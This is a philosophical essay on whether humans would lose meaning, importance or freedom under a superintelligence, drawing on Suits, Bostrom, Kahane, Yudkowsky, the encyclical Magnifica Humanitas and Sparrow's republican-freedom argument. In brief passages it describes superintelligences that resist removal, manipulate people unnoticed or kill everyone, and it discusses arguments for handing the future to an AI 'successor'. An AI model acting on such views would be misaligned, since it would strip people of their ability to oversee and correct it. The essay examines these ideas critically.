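Erspamer and Ridge also find a contradiction in Suits's book. By his definition, a game's rules must make players inefficient, and efficiency means using the least of some limited resource to reach a goal. A man who takes the long way home is playing a game if he has set himself the goal of arriving before sunset, but not if his time is unlimited. In Utopia no resource is limited, so nobody could be inefficient or play a game. In a sequel published after his death, Suits wrote that games create their own scarcity, as card games do by limiting players to fifty-two cards. But that scarcity matters only to winning, and since a player who breaks the rules hasn't won, the rules don't forbid any quicker way of winning.

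The contradiction is more a problem with Suits's wording than with golf. Erspamer and Ridge recommend Hurka's revision, in which players accept the rules because they make the game difficult. Hitting a hole in one on a long hole would be difficult in Utopia even if a golfer could also send the ball there by thought.

Boredom may be a bigger problem. The philosopher Christopher Yorke argues that people with endless time would work out the winning strategy in simple games, tire of games of luck and eventually exhaust even chess. We would then have no idea what games people in Utopia would play. This argument seems to demand too much of games, because one game can absorb people for decades, and they could then take up another. Even if a machine solved a game completely, humans might not be able to remember the solution.

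### Danaher's case for a life of games

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, argues that a life of games would be better than the working lives most people have now. People would leave economic production, scientific discovery and the relief of suffering largely to machines, and spend their time on games and with their families and friends. He adds a condition to Suits's definition of a game, which he calls triviality, meaning that the game serves no higher purpose and the players know it. Believers don't think that what they are doing is trivial, so Danaher disagrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes religion and consumerism as virtual reality games in which people already score points.

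The friendships, skills and disappointments in a trivial game can still be real. Danaher also thinks that games would suit craftspeople, who flourish by getting better at something for its own sake but have to work under economic pressure. A cabinetmaker with rent to pay can't spend three weeks on one drawer, but she could in the world Danaher imagines. However, part of the discipline of her craft comes from making drawers for someone who needs them to open. Without that person, she could keep the same standard but would have to find her own reason to do so.

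Danaher starts with Japan's *hikikomori*, about half a million young people who have withdrawn from society and live shut away at home. He doesn't want to make light of what many regard as a serious mental health condition, but he thinks withdrawing from economic life could be a way to flourish. The *hikikomori* are an awkward model for this, because they have withdrawn from other people as well as from work, and he wants people to keep their friends.

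Danaher once hoped that people could keep up with machines by merging with them, and so continue to do science and help others. He now thinks this is uncertain and might only draw people back into the world of work. His book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) compares that future with one in which people retreat into virtual worlds, and he prefers the second. He also warns that automation could turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and no longer change anything themselves. Games are a good remedy for passivity. The games Suits describes require players to accept rules for the sake of the challenge, which is something no pet can do. But winning at golf would give no one more say in how machines ran the world.

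### Bostrom's five layers

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom offers several kinds of good, including games, so that people who find one insufficient can go on to the next. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, treats these as a series of answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Bostrom starts with pleasure. People who could control their own brains might feel, on an ordinary walk in the woods, the joy they felt at the birth of their first child. He then turns to the texture of experience, meaning what people take pleasure in. A woman might improve her taste until she read Shakespeare as well as the best critics do, and enjoy what she now saw in the plays. People could have both kinds of enjoyment alone. Bostrom isn't sure whether great art would stay interesting over an enormously long life, but he suggests that tea might. Someone's 162,330th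 cup, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

People who pursue an activity for its own sake do something as well as feel something. Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with a Jane Austen novel by the fire. If he only wanted a close match at snooker, a machine would be a good opponent.

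Bostrom suggests artificial purpose for people who also want something to aim at. An artificial purpose is a goal someone sets up to have something to try for, such as climbing Everest on foot. In Hammerton's account, AI could also design challenges that make full use of a person's abilities, so even a hermit could have artificial purposes.

Involvement in society and culture is the only layer that requires other people. A footballer may want to win a cup because her town cares about it. A man may carry out his late grandmother's last wish, which was for her descendants to remember her, and no machine could take his place as her descendant. LessWrong's *Book Review* says that much of *Deep Utopia* is about how social interaction could give people enough purpose, so this layer matters a lot.

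### Promises and pledges

Suppose your friend Marta asks you to sing at her wedding and you promise you will. A machine could sing better, but she asked for you. You now have a reason to practise, and you will let her down if you don't turn up. The purpose is real, even though the two of you created it in a conversation that might never have happened. People already create many of their purposes this way, for example when they get married or agree to coach a children's team.

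Bostrom's example, as Alexander retells it, is stranger. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and if necessary alters his own brain to keep the pledge. The climber can now save him from sadness by reaching the top, and he has done some good by giving her a purpose. Alexander understandably finds this a little gimmicky. If the climber broke her leg, the kind thing would be to cancel the pledge, because the sadness would do nobody any good. Marta's wish is different, because it comes from her fondness for you and she wouldn't be better off without it. An arranged purpose is more convincing when the other person wants the thing for some reason besides giving you something to do.

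Practising and singing one song won't fill a year, so people would need longer commitments, such as a choir or a football league, in which others count on them every week. For these groups to last, their members would have to keep choosing them over the more attractive alternatives that a superintelligence could offer each of them.

### Handicaps you can drop

One objection is that an obstacle isn't real if you can remove it whenever you like. A climber who could call for an instant trip to the summit may seem to be only pretending to struggle.

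A climb is just as hard when a helicopter is available, and a golfer who knows she could carry the ball to the hole isn't pretending, because she doesn't believe anything false. Players start pretending when they tell themselves that the result is needed, as Suits predicted they would. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes a passage in which the Utopians decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They delude themselves into thinking that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others of this, and finally ban the computers. In time, carpentry and science seem vitally necessary again, and games go back to being pastimes.

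Mitchell reads the passage as an invitation to think about why we value work and play as we do. Taken as a prediction, it counts against a life of games, because the philosopher who wrote it thought very highly of games and still imagined that people who knew they were only playing would be unable to bear it. That doesn't make it true, and he offered it as part of a playful dialogue.

Some people would also want the danger to be real. Alexander's favourite idea in *Deep Utopia* is one that Bostrom mentions only in passing, a zone without rescue machines where a climber who falls will die. The zone removes the option of dropping the handicap, but a man in a crevasse might shout that he has changed his mind. Rescuers who stayed away would be letting him die to make his climb meaningful, while if they always came, the danger would no longer be real. Alexander suggests that people might agree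 on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether the law should allow zones without one.

He also doubts that sport would stay exciting. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, the winner might be whoever never missed a session, even for her mother's funeral. That would probably ruin the Olympics as a spectacle. It would matter less to someone who lifts weights in her garage to see if she can manage ten kilos more than last spring, because she would still have to do the lifting herself.

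Alexander then imagines people who go further and forget that they live in utopia. They could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of their previous lives. This resembles the experience machine, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank, without knowing it, while electrodes stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and we don't want to live entirely in a reality that people have made up.

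If he is right, pleasure and the feeling of purpose aren't enough. Most of us would think that the man in the tank who believes he is Napoleon is missing something, because he hasn't won a battle or commanded anyone. We would think so even though some people who refuse to enter the machine may only be attached to the lives they have, and might equally refuse to leave if they learned that they had been in it all along.

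The experience machine is an objection to false beliefs about what you are doing and who is with you, and a utopia of games doesn't require such beliefs. A golfer really does hit the ball. Virtual worlds don't always require them either. Two people who play chess online are really playing chess, and if they become friends, the friendship is real. Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia*, arguing that much of what we call virtual is real and that much of what we call reality is virtual.

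Some chosen projects don't need a handicap either. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* asks what scientists would do if aliens landed with all the knowledge we hope to discover. Learning what the aliens knew might take generations, and people would have to debate what it meant. A student of superhuman physics would be trying to understand something she didn't yet understand, so she wouldn't be playing a game. Studying would become another handicap she had chosen only if brain editing could give her the same understanding overnight.

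### What the reviewers of *Deep Utopia* found missing

Hammerton praises Bostrom's proposal for a culture that would educate people for leisure, with more room for conversation, nature, food and the arts. He is less satisfied with Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy, where effort would serve no purpose even in leisure. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that on Metz's theory people in utopia would lack one ingredient of a meaningful life, because they would no longer produce anything of value. Bostrom replies that people can also orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would give them more to appreciate. He also thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning.

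Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other. This is a serious gap, because we can't tell whether the beauty would make up for the lost meaning without knowing how much each contributes to a life. Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning, in which appreciation can be enough, against its competitors.

In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Book Review*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom is asking about people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". People elsewhere have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or as many descendants as there are stars, and Hanson expects culture to change at least as much as technology does. He may well be right, in which case our descendants might be content with a life that would depress us, or miserable in one that we would enjoy. The reviewer makes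 the related point that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. He thinks this argument is stronger than Bostrom's main ones and wonders why it gets so little space.

Alexander wanted a story set in Bostrom's utopia but isn't sure he could write one. He can imagine sport, communities and ritual, but not how they would fit together in a world without limits. Happy lives already make dull novels, so this isn't strong evidence that such lives would be empty. He also suggests that politics could be a source of meaning, which Bostrom barely discusses, because people would still have to settle questions like the one about the man in the crevasse. This would only work if people still made those decisions.

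*Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* objects on moral grounds to Bostrom's remark in an interview that young children and healthy retired people live well without working. The post replies that children can play all day only because adults work hard to support them, and that people who take without giving are freeloaders. Its author learned this in a fraternity, where thirty new members bussed tables and washed up for about a hundred diners, and anyone who shirked made more work for the rest. But if a machine did all the washing-up, nobody would burden the others by skipping it. The objection would still hold that people grow by giving something of value to others. Marta's wedding singer does that, though she gives less than the people who keep the water running.

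### Chapman's village

David Chapman's *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (26 October 2026) is more confident than any of them. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster, and Chapman uses the word for an AI future that goes surprisingly well. He argues that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones always replace them. He doesn't expect much meaning to disappear, and he thinks life might become far more meaningful than it is now.

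Chapman holds that meaning exists only in the here and now, and that people who look for it in the future are avoiding the present. On this view, it might on balance be good if superintelligence left them with nothing to hope for. The journalist Kelsey Piper, by contrast, worries about a hugely rich world with "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". *Humans Were Never in Control* quotes this passage in a somewhat annoyed tone.

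Chapman is right that a good dinner with friends doesn't get its meaning from anything that happens later. But having a purpose means working towards something in the future, as when someone practises a song in March to sing it at a wedding in June. His account may explain how life could have meaning after superintelligence, but it gives people less help in deciding what to do each day.

He is also unworried about the loss of work, which he thinks is meaningful only for a minority. Many people enjoy their colleagues' company but not the work itself, and he suggests keeping that companionship in a greatly improved version of village life. *Facing Momentous Warnings, from AI to Climate, Find Meaning and Value* quotes Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, who likewise finds meaning in relationships with other people here and now, whatever happens with AI.

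### Would people still need each other?

In *Work, Relevance, and Meaning*, a writer recalls that people depended on her chores in the village where she grew up. If she didn't milk the cow, there was no milk for the tea, and if she napped instead of fetching water, nobody could wash. A friend's children in the city can sleep until noon without inconveniencing anyone. The friend thinks they are lazy, but the writer suspects that nobody in their household needs their labour. She says that the village was poorer but that it needed her. She doesn't despair about AI, since she thinks people can find meaning outside paid work. Still, her memories raise a difficulty for Chapman, because his improved village would offer company but wouldn't need anyone's work.

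*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a short talk that its author calls speculative, predicts that AI will gradually reduce people's need for one another. In this view, the biggest changes will come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well, rather than from superintelligent agents that threaten human survival. If that is right, it threatens the layer of Bostrom's answer that depends on other people, and his other layers would worsen the decline by giving people better things to do alone.

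This could happen without anyone wanting it. Two neighbours become friends because one has a ladder and the other can fix a boiler. Parents get to know each other by collecting each other's children from school. If machines provided this help instead, many friendships would never start. Others might fade once each friend had an AI companion that was never tired or late.

However, need isn't the only reason people stay together, and it sometimes keeps them in bad relationships. A woman who stays with her husband because she can't afford the rent alone would benefit from needing him less. Grown-up children often still call their parents after they stop needing their money, and retired friends meet for lunch without any practical reason. Less need wouldn't necessarily end relationships like these, and they might improve if people had more time and fewer worries.

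The groups that could give people a lasting purpose are more fragile than a single friendship. In a choir of twenty-four, each singer has a purpose because the others rely on her. If six leave because they prefer singing at home with a flawless artificial choir, the other eighteen enjoy rehearsals less and have less reason to come, so more may leave. Every singer might have preferred the old choir to the result, but none of them could have kept it going alone.

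They could make rules to protect it, such as expecting members to turn up and excluding artificial voices. A village could also agree to mend its own roofs. This would closely resemble the Utopians' ban on houses made by computers, but the villagers wouldn't have to deceive themselves as the Utopians did. They could admit that a machine would mend the roof faster and say that they wanted a reason to spend Saturday on it together. It is harder to say whether that reason would keep them working on a wet Saturday in November, when a machine was available in the next village.

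## Would humanity lose its importance in history or in the universe?

A villager who has good friends and sings in the choir every week might still mind that humanity no longer did anything important. Humans have been the most capable beings they know of throughout recorded history, and the fate of other life on Earth now depends largely on them. The meaning step can therefore be applied to the species as well: if humanity's efforts and choices stopped making a difference, humanity would stop being important, even if every human had a good life.

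### Importance depends on what else exists

Many people already feel that humanity is unimportant when they look at the night sky. The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across, and the Earth is a speck in it. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) argues that size is the wrong thing to worry about, because pain is just as bad in a vast hall as in a cupboard. He adds that nearly all of that space is empty, and that a lifeless planet could explode without the loss of anything that matters.

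Kahane distinguishes a thing's value from its importance. A stain on your suit is just as bad after you witness a terrible accident as it was before. But the accident makes the stain less important, in that it no longer deserves your attention.

Our importance in the universe depends on whether anyone else is in it, which nobody knows. If there is no life elsewhere, everything of value is on Earth. Most people think humans have more value than other animals, and if they are right, humans taken together would be the most important thing in the universe. If the universe is full of other civilisations, ours makes hardly any difference to how well things go overall. The Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post *Anybody out there* (2016) describes us in that case as "important to no one but ourselves".

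A later paper by Kahane, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, makes the comparison more exact. Something's importance in a domain, such as a career, a country or the whole universe, depends on how much difference it makes to the total value there, compared with other things in that domain. Ben Jonson would have been a more important figure in Elizabethan literature if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same.

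The philosopher David Benatar objects that humans can't be important in the universe, because nothing they do on Earth has any effect beyond it. Hughes thinks that causal power on that scale is what people really crave. To test this, Kahane imagines a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. It would give us enormous causal power without making anything better or worse, and he doubts that people would be eager to use it in the hope of becoming important.

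Kahane also argues that something can be important without causing anything elsewhere. If a fairly pleasant life ends with a short period of extreme agony, the agony matters a great deal to how the life went, although it can't affect the earlier years. Similarly, life on Earth could determine how good the universe is overall without affecting any other part of it. Kahane adds that Franz Kafka would have been an important writer even if his friend Max Brod had destroyed his work, as Kafka asked. This example is harder to accept, since a novel nobody reads may be great without being important, but the agony example is enough for his argument.

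### Adding a superintelligence

Kahane's argument is about aliens, but a superintelligence would change the comparison too. How it did so would depend on whether it had experiences.

If a superintelligence felt nothing, most people would say it had no value in itself, though someone who values reason for its own sake might disagree. If it had none, humans could stop doing anything useful and still account for most of the value on Earth, and most of the value in the universe if there is no life elsewhere. The meaning step would then be false for the species, because human lives would be important even though human efforts and choices no longer affected how things turned out.

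This kind of importance is unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to becoming a pet, though. On the same theory, a thing is also important for what it brings about, so a machine that kept ten billion people alive and well would be enormously important. People would be important in the way that a patient under anaesthetic is important in an operating theatre, where everyone else is there because of her and she does nothing. By the same reasoning, a cat that lived alone with an unfeeling robot would be the most important thing in the house.

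If the machines did have experiences, they would compete with humans for importance. Musk estimates that at least 99% of all intelligence will eventually be digital, according to Arena Magazine. Suppose there were ten billion humans and 990 billion digital minds, each with as much value as one human. Humans would account for 1% of the total value. If each digital mind had a hundred times the value of a human, the human share would be about 0.01%.

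None of the ten billion would have a worse life because of this. They would love their children as much as before, and a broken leg would hurt just as much. Kahane allows that rarity can make something more valuable, as when a broken antique statue is the only one of its kind. Humans would lose some of that extra value if machines became conscious. But that value can't be what makes it wrong to hurt someone. The world's population has doubled since the 1970s, and hurting a person is no less wrong now.

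Lower importance might still have practical consequences. On Kahane's theory, important things deserve more attention, so an impartial superintelligence might give most of its attention to the digital minds. In the comfortable future that the pet argument assumes, it would still have plenty of attention left for humans. Things can also be important for a particular person, so a man would still have reason to give more attention to his sister than to a trillion strangers.

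### The main characters

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks humans would lose something largely unrelated to their share of the universe's value. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, the utopian society in a series of science-fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and beautiful, can have nearly anything they ask for, and usually live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. According to a passage Yudkowsky quotes from the first novel, the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", and it justifies its easy life by doing good works among less advanced civilisations.

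Yudkowsky compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children join the lion Aslan against the White Witch. Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats the Witch himself, so the children are "just along for the ride". In Yudkowsky's view, the Minds likewise "usurp the role of main character". He asks whether we would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around, and he expects that many of us would. His objection is to their presence rather than to their interference with people, which better laws might prevent.

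He argues that the Culture's charity work is not an answer either, because the Minds could do it better and faster, and because it would end when nobody was left to rescue. In his view, either the Culture's way of life is good enough to justify itself or it needs to change. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* is harsher, calling even the Culture's human secret agents a sham because the Minds could build better artificial ones. Banks's plots partly support both complaints. A review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), notes that some of the novels follow a character with a mission, while in others the real action takes place "far above the main characters".

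One reply is that most people never had a major role in history. Kahane points out that even if humanity turns out to be supremely important, each of us is one person among billions. We are "merely drops in this ocean", and he concludes that other people make individuals insignificant. A farm labourer in 1300 had no influence on the king's wars and presumably didn't expect any. If she had no major role in history, a superintelligence could hardly have taken one from her.

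This shows that most individuals would lose little importance on the scale of world history. But Yudkowsky is talking about humanity as a whole, and people can care about what they are part of. Kahane himself says it can matter to us that we matter together. He thinks a minor contribution to philosophy means more if thousands of other civilisations haven't already done the same work. Lederman similarly wishes to feel part of a joint effort.

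The labourer was also important in her village, so it matters where a superintelligence is, as well as whether it exists. Yudkowsky already believes that the universe contains vast numbers of minds far greater than his. This doesn't trouble him, but he objects to having them "on your same playing field". Kahane's domains help to explain the difference. An unknown civilisation in another galaxy would make humanity less important in the universe but no less important on Earth, just as poets in China didn't reduce Jonson's standing in London. A superintelligence that ran the county would make people less important there.

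Yudkowsky doesn't want to prevent greater minds forever, but he would like people to become more intelligent first, at a pace that is good for them, and then decide what kinds of minds to create. Until then, he would prefer any superintelligence to have no experiences, partly because creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone. He says he won't, on his own authority, create a conscious superintelligence that might decide it was humanity's successor.

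If a superintelligence had no feelings, humans would still be the only people, and on Kahane's theory they would keep most of their importance. But that alone wouldn't make them the main characters. If Aslan were a machine with no inner life, he would still defeat the witch, and the children would still have little effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore works only if the machine also leaves people to do things for themselves.

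One reader raised a further problem in the comments on the essay. Someone among the world's billions would want to become as intelligent as possible immediately, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Holding her back until the others were ready would prevent this, but the reader thought it morally odd to limit one person's intelligence for the sake of other people's importance. Enforcing the limit would also require a powerful authority, which people might resent as much as they would have resented the Minds.

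### Producing a successor

Some people think humanity's role in history is to produce the machines that will surpass it. When Musk first compared humanity to a bootloader, in August 2014, he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that, unfortunately, it was becoming more probable that we were. In April 2025, as Arena Magazine reports, he repeated the comparison without saying he hoped it was wrong.

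Others have welcomed the idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and thought humanity could eventually retire and leave the future to them, as parents do. The writer Daniel Faggella argues that AI research should aim at a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that we would be glad to let it decide the future instead of us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI training method reinforcement learning, has asked whether it is so bad if humans aren't "the final form of intelligent life". He was discussing a case in which AI kills everyone, whereas the pet argument imagines humans living in comfort. Someone could accept that machines will surpass us and still think it would be wrong for them to kill us.

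An Arena Magazine article gives the most explicit argument that building a superintelligence is what humans are for. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. The article argues that humans could have a purpose in the same sense, and that building a superintelligence would be that purpose if the superintelligence turns out to be our largest effect on the universe.

Finches have beaks suited to cracking nuts because earlier finches with such beaks cracked more nuts and left more offspring. No earlier humans had more children because they built a superintelligence. Evolution can't select traits for effects they haven't yet had, so a future machine can't explain why humans exist. A woman's only lasting effect on the world might be a house fire, but that wouldn't make starting it the purpose of her life. Similarly, superintelligence may be the most important thing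 we ever make without being the reason we are here.

A purpose would also have to be one we could be glad of. The Arena Magazine article illustrates this with another of Nozick's thought experiments, in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. We would then know what we were made for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of human life. The article argues that building a superintelligence is a better purpose. It is cosmic in scale, and it is also personal, because companies train AI on nearly everything people have written, including their tweets. The article also suggests that if the universe has some ultimate meaning, superintelligent minds would be much more likely than we are to find it.

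Whether we could be glad of such a purpose depends on what the machines would be like. If they felt nothing and cared about nothing worthwhile, they could rebuild a thousand galaxies without benefiting anyone, and the size of their effect would not make humanity's part in it worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in reply to people who accuse them of caring only about humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build a superintelligence one day, but they think one built in haste may not be conscious and, even if it were, would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI without feelings kills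 everyone and then fills galaxy after galaxy with extremely complex puppet shows, no two alike, that have no audience.

They conclude that people who care about future minds should want humanity to stop and learn far more before it builds any. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor could agree, since the puppet shows wouldn't count as worthy. They would then disagree only about how likely a good successor is and how long we should wait for one. Soares's parable also applies, to some extent, to the comfortable future in the pet argument. A superintelligence that kept humans safe and happy would clearly do some good, but its kindness wouldn't prove that it had any experiences. If it had none, it could take excellent care of humans without being a worthy successor to them.

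Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that humans should not hand the universe over to a successor, however tempting it may become to see ourselves as a "transitional stage" toward something better. He thinks only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and so fully understand what their actions do to others. Without that understanding, he argues, an AI's ethics would be as unreliable as a psychopath's imitation of sympathy. He therefore wants humans to keep the lead even if AI outperforms them at almost everything else.

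Stewart gives a reason to be wary of giving power to something that can't suffer. He is less convincing when he claims that only a biological nervous system could ever produce feelings, which he mostly asserts without proof. Feelings don't guarantee good leadership either, since human tyrants have had them too. And if he is wrong and machines can feel, his argument gives humans no special claim to be in charge.

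### Worth that God gives

Many religious believers would say that human worth has never depended on humans being the most capable beings. Pope Leo XIV set out a Catholic version of this view in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, which he signed on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

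The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes what it calls ontological dignity, which human beings have "simply by virtue of existing, of having been willed, created and loved by God" (quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of 'Magnifica Humanitas'*). According to a summary published by the Catholic Climate Covenant (2026), this dignity doesn't depend on a person's circumstances or abilities. If that is right, a superintelligence couldn't reduce anyone's dignity by being better at everything, just as a woman keeps all of hers when she can no longer work, speak or recognise her family.

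This dignity differs from importance in Kahane's sense because it doesn't depend on a comparison. Kahane thinks belief in God should make humans seem less important, because they would hardly count next to a perfect being of infinite value, and there might be angels in between. He finds it odd that people expect religion to put humanity at the centre, since humans have a real chance of being there only if God doesn't exist. Yudkowsky likewise says Christianity has the same flaw as Narnia, in that its hero leaves the other characters with nothing they need to do.

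But believers have lived with the idea of a far greater being for thousands of years, and it hasn't generally made them think their lives are unimportant. They can answer Kahane and Yudkowsky by saying that God can want people without needing them. A critic might reply that dog owners also love their dogs without needing them. Catholic teaching, however, gives people a more active role than a dog's. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" and that they find fulfilment in giving themselves to others. *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), from the Vatican's International Theological Commission, describes the human person as "an agent in history" in a chapter on life as a vocation, or calling.

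A superintelligence would leave a calling of this kind mostly intact. People could still pray, forgive each other and sit with the dying, even if a machine could say more comforting things. But the Church still cares who makes the decisions. In a passage quoted in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls for the world to "disarm" AI, meaning to keep it from dominating humanity and to free it from monopoly control. He evidently thinks people could suffer a serious wrong even if their dignity is secure.

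For people who share the faith, this answer is more complete than any secular one because it covers both the individual and the species. It offers much less to everyone else. Most atheists agree that a person's worth doesn't depend on her abilities, but they have no reason to think that anyone gave humanity a part in a larger plan.

### No role to lose

An atheist might instead reply that humanity never had such a part. If nothing outside nature is directing events, history has no set direction, and there is no plan in which humans could lose their place. Benatar writes that "we serve no purpose in the cosmos", which he finds depressing. Kahane accepts that we exist by a kind of accident and that other beings as good as us, or better, might have evolved instead, but he asks, "so what?"

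The philosopher Bernard Williams went further, arguing that in a universe without God there is no cosmic point of view, so our activities can be significant or insignificant only from our own. On this view, a superintelligence couldn't show that human life was unimportant by comparing it with something grander, because nobody has the authority to make that comparison on behalf of the universe. Kahane disagrees. He says that even if things have value only because we care about them, we can still ask how much of what has value is here and how much is elsewhere. We often make such comparisons on Earth, and he sees no reason they would be impossible on a larger scale.

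The naturalist answer is convincing about teleological significance, if that means a role that someone or something assigned to us. But humans could still lose other kinds of importance. The only doctor in a remote valley has no appointed place in the universe, but she matters a great deal to the people there, and she will matter less when a hospital opens. Humanity's importance on Earth could fall in the same way, even if no one assigned it.

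Humans have also given themselves roles. Governments and scientists now track asteroids that might hit the Earth, a job no other species has been able to do. If a superintelligence took over this job, an asteroid would be even less likely to wipe us out. Few people would want the job back just to feel important, though some might still miss belonging to the species that did it.

The same answer counts against the idea that humanity is a bootloader. If nobody assigned humans a role in history, then building their successors is not their assigned role either. People who decide not to build a superintelligence, or to wait two hundred years first, would not be failing to fulfill their purpose.

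## Would well-treated humans be unfree, as pets are?

Someone who never expected a role in history may still expect to run her own life. According to the status step, someone in the care of a more capable agent that decides for her is its pet or its child. The best-known objection to being a pet is that pets aren't free. Robert Sparrow makes this objection, starting from Minsky's remark about pets and relying on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who has revived an idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic.

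### The slave with a kind master

Suppose a slave in ancient Rome runs his master's pottery shop. The master is fond of him and hasn't given him an order in eleven years, so the slave chooses his own hours and spends his evenings as he likes. But the master could sell him tomorrow, and nobody would prevent it. Most of us would call the slave unfree, even though nobody interferes with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* describes the slave of a kind or lazy master as the most famous example in the republican tradition.

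The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices, and he pictured the options in a free choice as open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door whenever he liked. Even if he never shuts one, you go through only because he lets you. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Even someone with good intentions dominates you to the extent that he can interfere in your choices and you don't control how he does it.

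Berlin pointed out that a prisoner can't become free by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, she can't become free by charming a guard into leaving her cell unlocked, because he could lock it again.

Interference includes more than force. To stop you cycling, I could run over your bicycle, slash its tyre so that you have to repair it first, or tell you that only idiots ride bicycles like yours. A superintelligence might be so good at manipulating people in this last way that they never noticed.

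Depending on something is different from being under its power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, links freedom to independence from another's will and distinguishes this from self-sufficiency. A farmer who depends on rain is free in this sense, because rain has no will. Someone who gets all her food from machines may be free too, unless something could decide to stop the deliveries and she could do nothing about it.

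### Sparrow's argument

In a published reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument as a series of premises. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

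It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for our benefit. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, as a good civil service does. But he points out that citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Like the slave in the pottery shop, people would be safe only because the one with power over them didn't want to harm them.

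Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us so that we feed them, and to have trouble planning while they worry about its reaction. These harms would shrink if people came to trust it. After a century of excellent treatment, they might plan as calmly as anyone does now, so the argument has to depend on the AI's power itself.

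Sparrow concludes that working out how to make AI friendly is a distraction. He thinks that if there is a real risk that research will produce a superintelligence, a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt it. Luck explains the reasoning with an analogy. Most people board a plane although it might crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended days later with everyone alive, they would stay at home whatever the odds.

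But the hijacked passengers get nothing in return, and people under a friendly superintelligence might get a great deal. They should want other things besides freedom. A woman dying of cancer might sensibly put herself in the power of the one doctor who could cure her. Sparrow accepts that we might, in some circumstances, have to agree to become an AI's pets, though he says the benefits would need to be spectacular. An end to cancer and dementia might qualify. His premises show at most that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback, and people could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh it.

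### An AI that could never turn on people

The fourth premise would be false if designers could build an AI incapable of wanting to act against people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such restricted desires would be a genuine agent. He adds that fixing its desires would make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for us. On agency, Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

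Pettit's theory seems to allow for a machine like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a powerful person continues to dominate others unless an outside check prevents him from interfering or something internal, such as a deep-seated neurosis, disables him. A limit the AI could never overcome might count as disabling it. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could maintain a state that dominates nobody.

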